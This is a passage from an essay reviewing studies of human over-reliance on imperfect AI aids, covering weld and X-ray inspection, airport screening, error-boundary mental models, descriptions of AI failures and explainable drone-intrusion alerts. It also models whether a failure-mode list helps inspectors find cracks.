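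This isn't surprising, because "not always correct" applies equally to all 36 defects and gives the trainee no reason to look harder at any of them. An explicit failure mode, such as "misses small defects near the edge", would give the trainee a reason to look harder at those defects.

Trainees who noticed one of the aid's errors among the first seven indications accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who noticed one later. An early error may put people on their guard, or careful people may both notice errors sooner and accept fewer of them. Bertović randomised the order of the maps, so she could have told these explanations apart by grouping trainees by when the first error appeared instead of when they noticed it. At Ringhals, no early error had put the analysts on guard, and after a few good days they no longer read all the data.

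### Bombs without a red frame

Adrian Schwaninger's group in Switzerland studies airport screeners, whose work resembles inspection because they search X-ray images for rare targets. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) analysed results from 98 professional screeners. Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds per image. In 48 of the images, an electronic device contained a gun, a knife or a bomb.

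A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around 12 of the 16 bombs and around 34 harmless areas, for a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. The team told the screeners these rates and let them practise on 56 images with feedback. One group saw the devices in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags, where they are harder to search. A third group saw the trays without the detector's help.

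| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners reported | 58% | 46% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found by screener and detector | About 50% | About 40% |

The detector helped the screeners who had the trays find more bombs than the group without the detector. But both aided groups found far fewer than the 75% of bombs the detector marked on its own, because they dismissed many correct frames.

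Only 12 of the 46 frames (26%) marked a bomb, and people who see many false alarms start to ignore the true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The same team had seen this in an earlier test with 122 screeners (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*). When only 30% of alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. In industrial inspection, the share of true alarms can be far lower than 30%.

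Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with a frame to a further search instead of letting a screener clear it. The earlier study *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* also found that this improved detection, with slightly more false alarms. It would catch the framed bombs that screeners wrongly clear, but it wouldn't help find the unframed ones.

The team blames over-reliance for the missed unframed bombs. I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each screener saw only four such bombs and they may have been unusually hard to recognise. The group without the detector viewed the same trays, so its results for those four bombs would show how much harder they were, but the team didn't publish those results.

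Although the screeners knew that the detector found only 75% of bombs, they missed most of the bombs it didn't find. They had no description of the bombs it tended to miss.

### Errors that a person can learn

To use such a description, a person has to turn it into expectations about particular images. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) defines a person's mental model of an AI as a function m(x), where x is an input such as an image. The function equals T if the person trusts the AI to get that input right and F if not.

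A matching function c(x) equals T where the AI is right and F where it is wrong. The error boundary separates those two sets of inputs. Where m is T but c is F, the person accepts a wrong answer. Where m is F but c is T, they waste effort on a correct answer and may replace it with a wrong one. Disclosing failure modes is meant to bring m closer to c.

In other work, Bansal and colleagues found that people worked best with AI systems whose error boundaries were simple and predictable. Imagine three weld-inspection networks that each miss 5% of cracks:

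- Network A misses cracks on the far side of the weld and no others.
- Network B misses far-side cracks, but only deep ones in thick pipe scanned with an old probe.
- Network C misses cracks with no discernible pattern.

An analyst can remember A's rule and scan those welds from both sides. B's rule is just as reliable but is easy to misremember or apply in the wrong place. For C, the analyst can only reread everything. Most lines in the failure table from the Oak Ridge weld tests have the simple form of A's rule, although the network's behavior didn't match them perfectly.

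By this reasoning, a team could do better with a less accurate AI if its errors are easier to predict. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests this after a study with a battle game. The researchers planted failures in the AI, such as one that made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood the AI better chose better moments to use it. They could also avoid a failure, for example by luring enemies out of that corner. An inspector who rescans a weld from the other side does much the same. But some players may simply have been better both at working out the AI's rules and at playing the game.

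Bansal and colleagues are mainly concerned that an updated AI system can be more accurate overall and still make errors on inputs where users have learned to trust the old version. Inspectors who get a new list of failure modes with an update therefore also have to unlearn the old list.

### Describing an AI's errors in three tasks

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) reported the most direct test of disclosure in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people online and gave each person one of three classification tasks. Within each task, they randomly assigned people to work alone, with an AI, or with the same AI plus short descriptions of its systematic errors. Each of the nine groups had 25 people before the researchers excluded 16 in total, mostly for failing an attention check.

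Each participant classified 30 items. The AI was a mock-up with accuracy fixed at 95% on 20 ordinary items, 40% on five items from a group it was weak on, and 20% on five from another such group.

| Task | AI 40% accurate | AI 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Tell real hotel reviews from fake ones | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Sort satellite images into ten classes | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
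| Identify ten species of bird | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

When an item belonged to a weak group, people in the third arm saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". People in both AI arms were told that the AI was 90% accurate overall, although its real accuracy on the 30 items was 73%.

People given descriptions classified reviews more accurately than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points (95% interval). For birds, the gain was 0 to 16 points, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. For satellite images, accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three groups. People were already about 90% accurate at that task without help, so a weaker AI could add little.

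These gains combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the descriptions. Comparing the two arms that had an AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

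Descriptions clearly helped with one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own but did worse when they saw the AI's answer. Adding the description reversed that drop in accuracy. This is the best evidence that disclosure can reduce over-reliance.

Warning people about an AI's errors doesn't always help. In the review task, the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, so people could have been right about 80% of them by always choosing the opposite answer. Yet the description made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI because they couldn't judge the reviews well themselves. An inspector told that a network misses far-side cracks could have the same problem if the scan shows too little for a person to recognise one.

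Warnings about missed cracks are also harder to target. If the AI's answer is "red-headed woodpecker", the software can attach a warning to that answer. But when a network misses a crack, its output is the same as for sound metal, so a warning attached to that output would appear on nearly every result. The software has to base the warning on other information, such as the beam angle or the location in the weld.

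People in the third arm also relied somewhat more on the AI for ordinary items, which had no description. Cabrera and colleagues consider this a second benefit, although the difference from the AI-only arm was not significant. The extra reliance helped here because the AI was 95% accurate on those items, but it would be dangerous if the list had left out a serious weakness.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short, easy to act on, and limited to errors that are common or serious, because people start to ignore warnings they see constantly and too much detail can overwhelm them. They cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which a more transparent model made people worse at spotting its errors, apparently by giving them too much to take in. That finding directly challenges the hope that inspectors will catch more errors with a glass-box model.

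### Explanations of drone alerts

Cabrera and colleagues described when an AI fails but not why it gave a particular answer. In an experiment from August 2026, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues instead gave people reasons for each answer but no list of failure modes. They studied software that detects cyberattacks on drones from network traffic and flight data.

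They divided 57 people with some experience of AI into three equal groups. The control group saw only the software's verdict. The dashboard group could also open charts of Shapley values and other explanations, and the conversational group could ask a language model about the same evidence. Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts, and the software was right on 14 and wrong on six. Participants gave an answer before and after using their interface.

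Recording both answers makes it possible to measure reliance in two parts. Nguyen and colleagues take their measures from Schemmer and colleagues (2022). In their usual form, relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct one / wrong first answers where the AI was correct

and relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is

RSR = correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong / correct first answers where the AI was wrong

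Suppose an operator starts with six wrong answers where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on three of them. Their RAIR is 3/6, or 0.5. If they start with four correct answers where the AI is wrong, and keep only one, their RSR is 1/4, or 0.25. Ideally, both measures would be 1. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

| | Control | Dashboard | Conversation |
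|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved decisions overall, but participants with explanations did little better than the 70% accuracy they would have achieved by accepting every AI verdict. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers but also gave up more of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. Trust ratings did not reflect the difference between the interfaces, at 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the conversation.

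The fall in self-reliance is based on few cases, because each person could have at most six correct answers that the AI contradicted. The paper's test statistics also look too large. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives about 10 for RSR instead of 38, which would still be significant, but between 1 and 2 for RAIR instead of 11, which would not be significant. With 19 people in each group, the gap in RSR between the dashboard and the conversation could also be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that people who could question a language model defended their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

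This experiment tested monitoring rather than inspection, since participants reviewed alerts that the software had already selected and nobody had to search for an attack it had missed. The errors also had no obvious boundary, because the team mixed confident and hesitant verdicts so that participants couldn't use confidence as a guide. Still, the result is a reason for caution about aids that give reasons for their verdicts but no information about when they fail. A sentence such as "often mistakes heavy traffic for an attack" might have given operators a reason to keep their own answer, and the same two measures could show whether it did.

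### When a list helps and when it hurts

A plant that wants inspectors to check unflagged data has to weigh the extra cracks they find in the listed places against any they miss elsewhere as a result. Suppose a network flags 900 of 1,000 cracks and inspectors recognise all of those. The inspectors look quickly through the data containing the other 100. Without a list, they find 40% of those, so the team detects 940 cracks in total.

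Now the plant tells the inspectors that the network misses cracks on the far side of the weld, which account for 60 of the 100 it missed. They look harder there and find 80% of them, or 48 cracks. If they search everywhere else as before, they find 16 of the other 40, and the team's total rises to 964.

The list could also make them less careful elsewhere, if they take it to mean that the network is dependable everywhere else. Suppose they then find only 20% of unlisted cracks. The table compares a list that covers most of the network's misses with one that covers few of them, perhaps because the plant has many old repair welds and the test specimens had none:

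| List | Listed cracks found | Unlisted cracks found | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 of 100 | 940 |
| Covers 60 misses, same care elsewhere | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 964 |
| Covers 60 misses, less care elsewhere | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 956 |
| Covers 20 misses, less care elsewhere | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 932 |

In the last row, every statement on the list is true and the team still finds eight fewer cracks than it would without one.

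If the list covers L of the network's misses and leaves out U, and inspectors find a share a of unflagged cracks without a list, b of the listed ones with it and d of the unlisted ones with it, the number of extra cracks found is

L(b − a) − U(a − d)

With these figures, each listed crack adds 0.4 and each unlisted one subtracts 0.2, so the list helps only if it covers more than a third of the cracks the network misses. A plant can't easily check this, because it would have to know about misses nobody has listed.

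The drop from 40% to 20% is invented. Cabrera and colleagues' participants showed a slight tendency to rely more on the AI where they saw no description, but none of these studies measured the effect on missed flaws. That effect matters more because Cabrera and colleagues sensibly advise keeping lists short, which also leaves them incomplete.

A plant could check whether a list makes inspectors less careful by occasionally inserting virtual flaws of unlisted types into the unflagged data. If inspectors found fewer of these flaws after the plant introduced the list, the plant would know that the list was causing inspectors to miss flaws.

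### A missing trial with inspectors

None of the experiments described here compares qualified NDT inspectors who know an AI's failure modes with inspectors who don't. Bertović's study came closest in its participants and task, but she told her trainees only how reliable the aid was in general. Cabrera and colleagues tested the effect of disclosing failure modes, but in tasks involving birds, hotel reviews and satellite images.

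*Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper on decisions in AI-supported NDT, recommends training, explainable systems and a careful division of tasks between people and machines. It draws on research into intuition and errors of judgment. That research gives reasons to expect these measures to help, but it doesn't measure how many flaws inspectors would find with them.

A little evidence suggests that feedback helps inspectors. In *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, nine inspectors in Level 3 training used software that showed them their hits, misses and false calls after each image. Their probability of detection (POD) seemed to improve, but the group was very small, and the feedback covered the inspectors' own errors, not an AI's. An aid could use the same format to show inspectors examples of the flaws it misses.

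Bertović's task would be a good starting point for the missing trial. One group would check the aid's reports as before, and another would first read a one-sentence description of the defects the aid tends to miss. Her trainees accepted an average of 1.75 of the aid's three misses (standard deviation 1.07). The trial would need just over 50 people per group to detect a one-third reduction in that average with the usual statistical power.

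The organisers would also have to add some misses that the description doesn't cover, and count those separately. Otherwise a benefit for the listed defects could hide a loss among the rest. A third group with no aid would show how hard each defect is to find, which neither Bertović nor the airport study reported.
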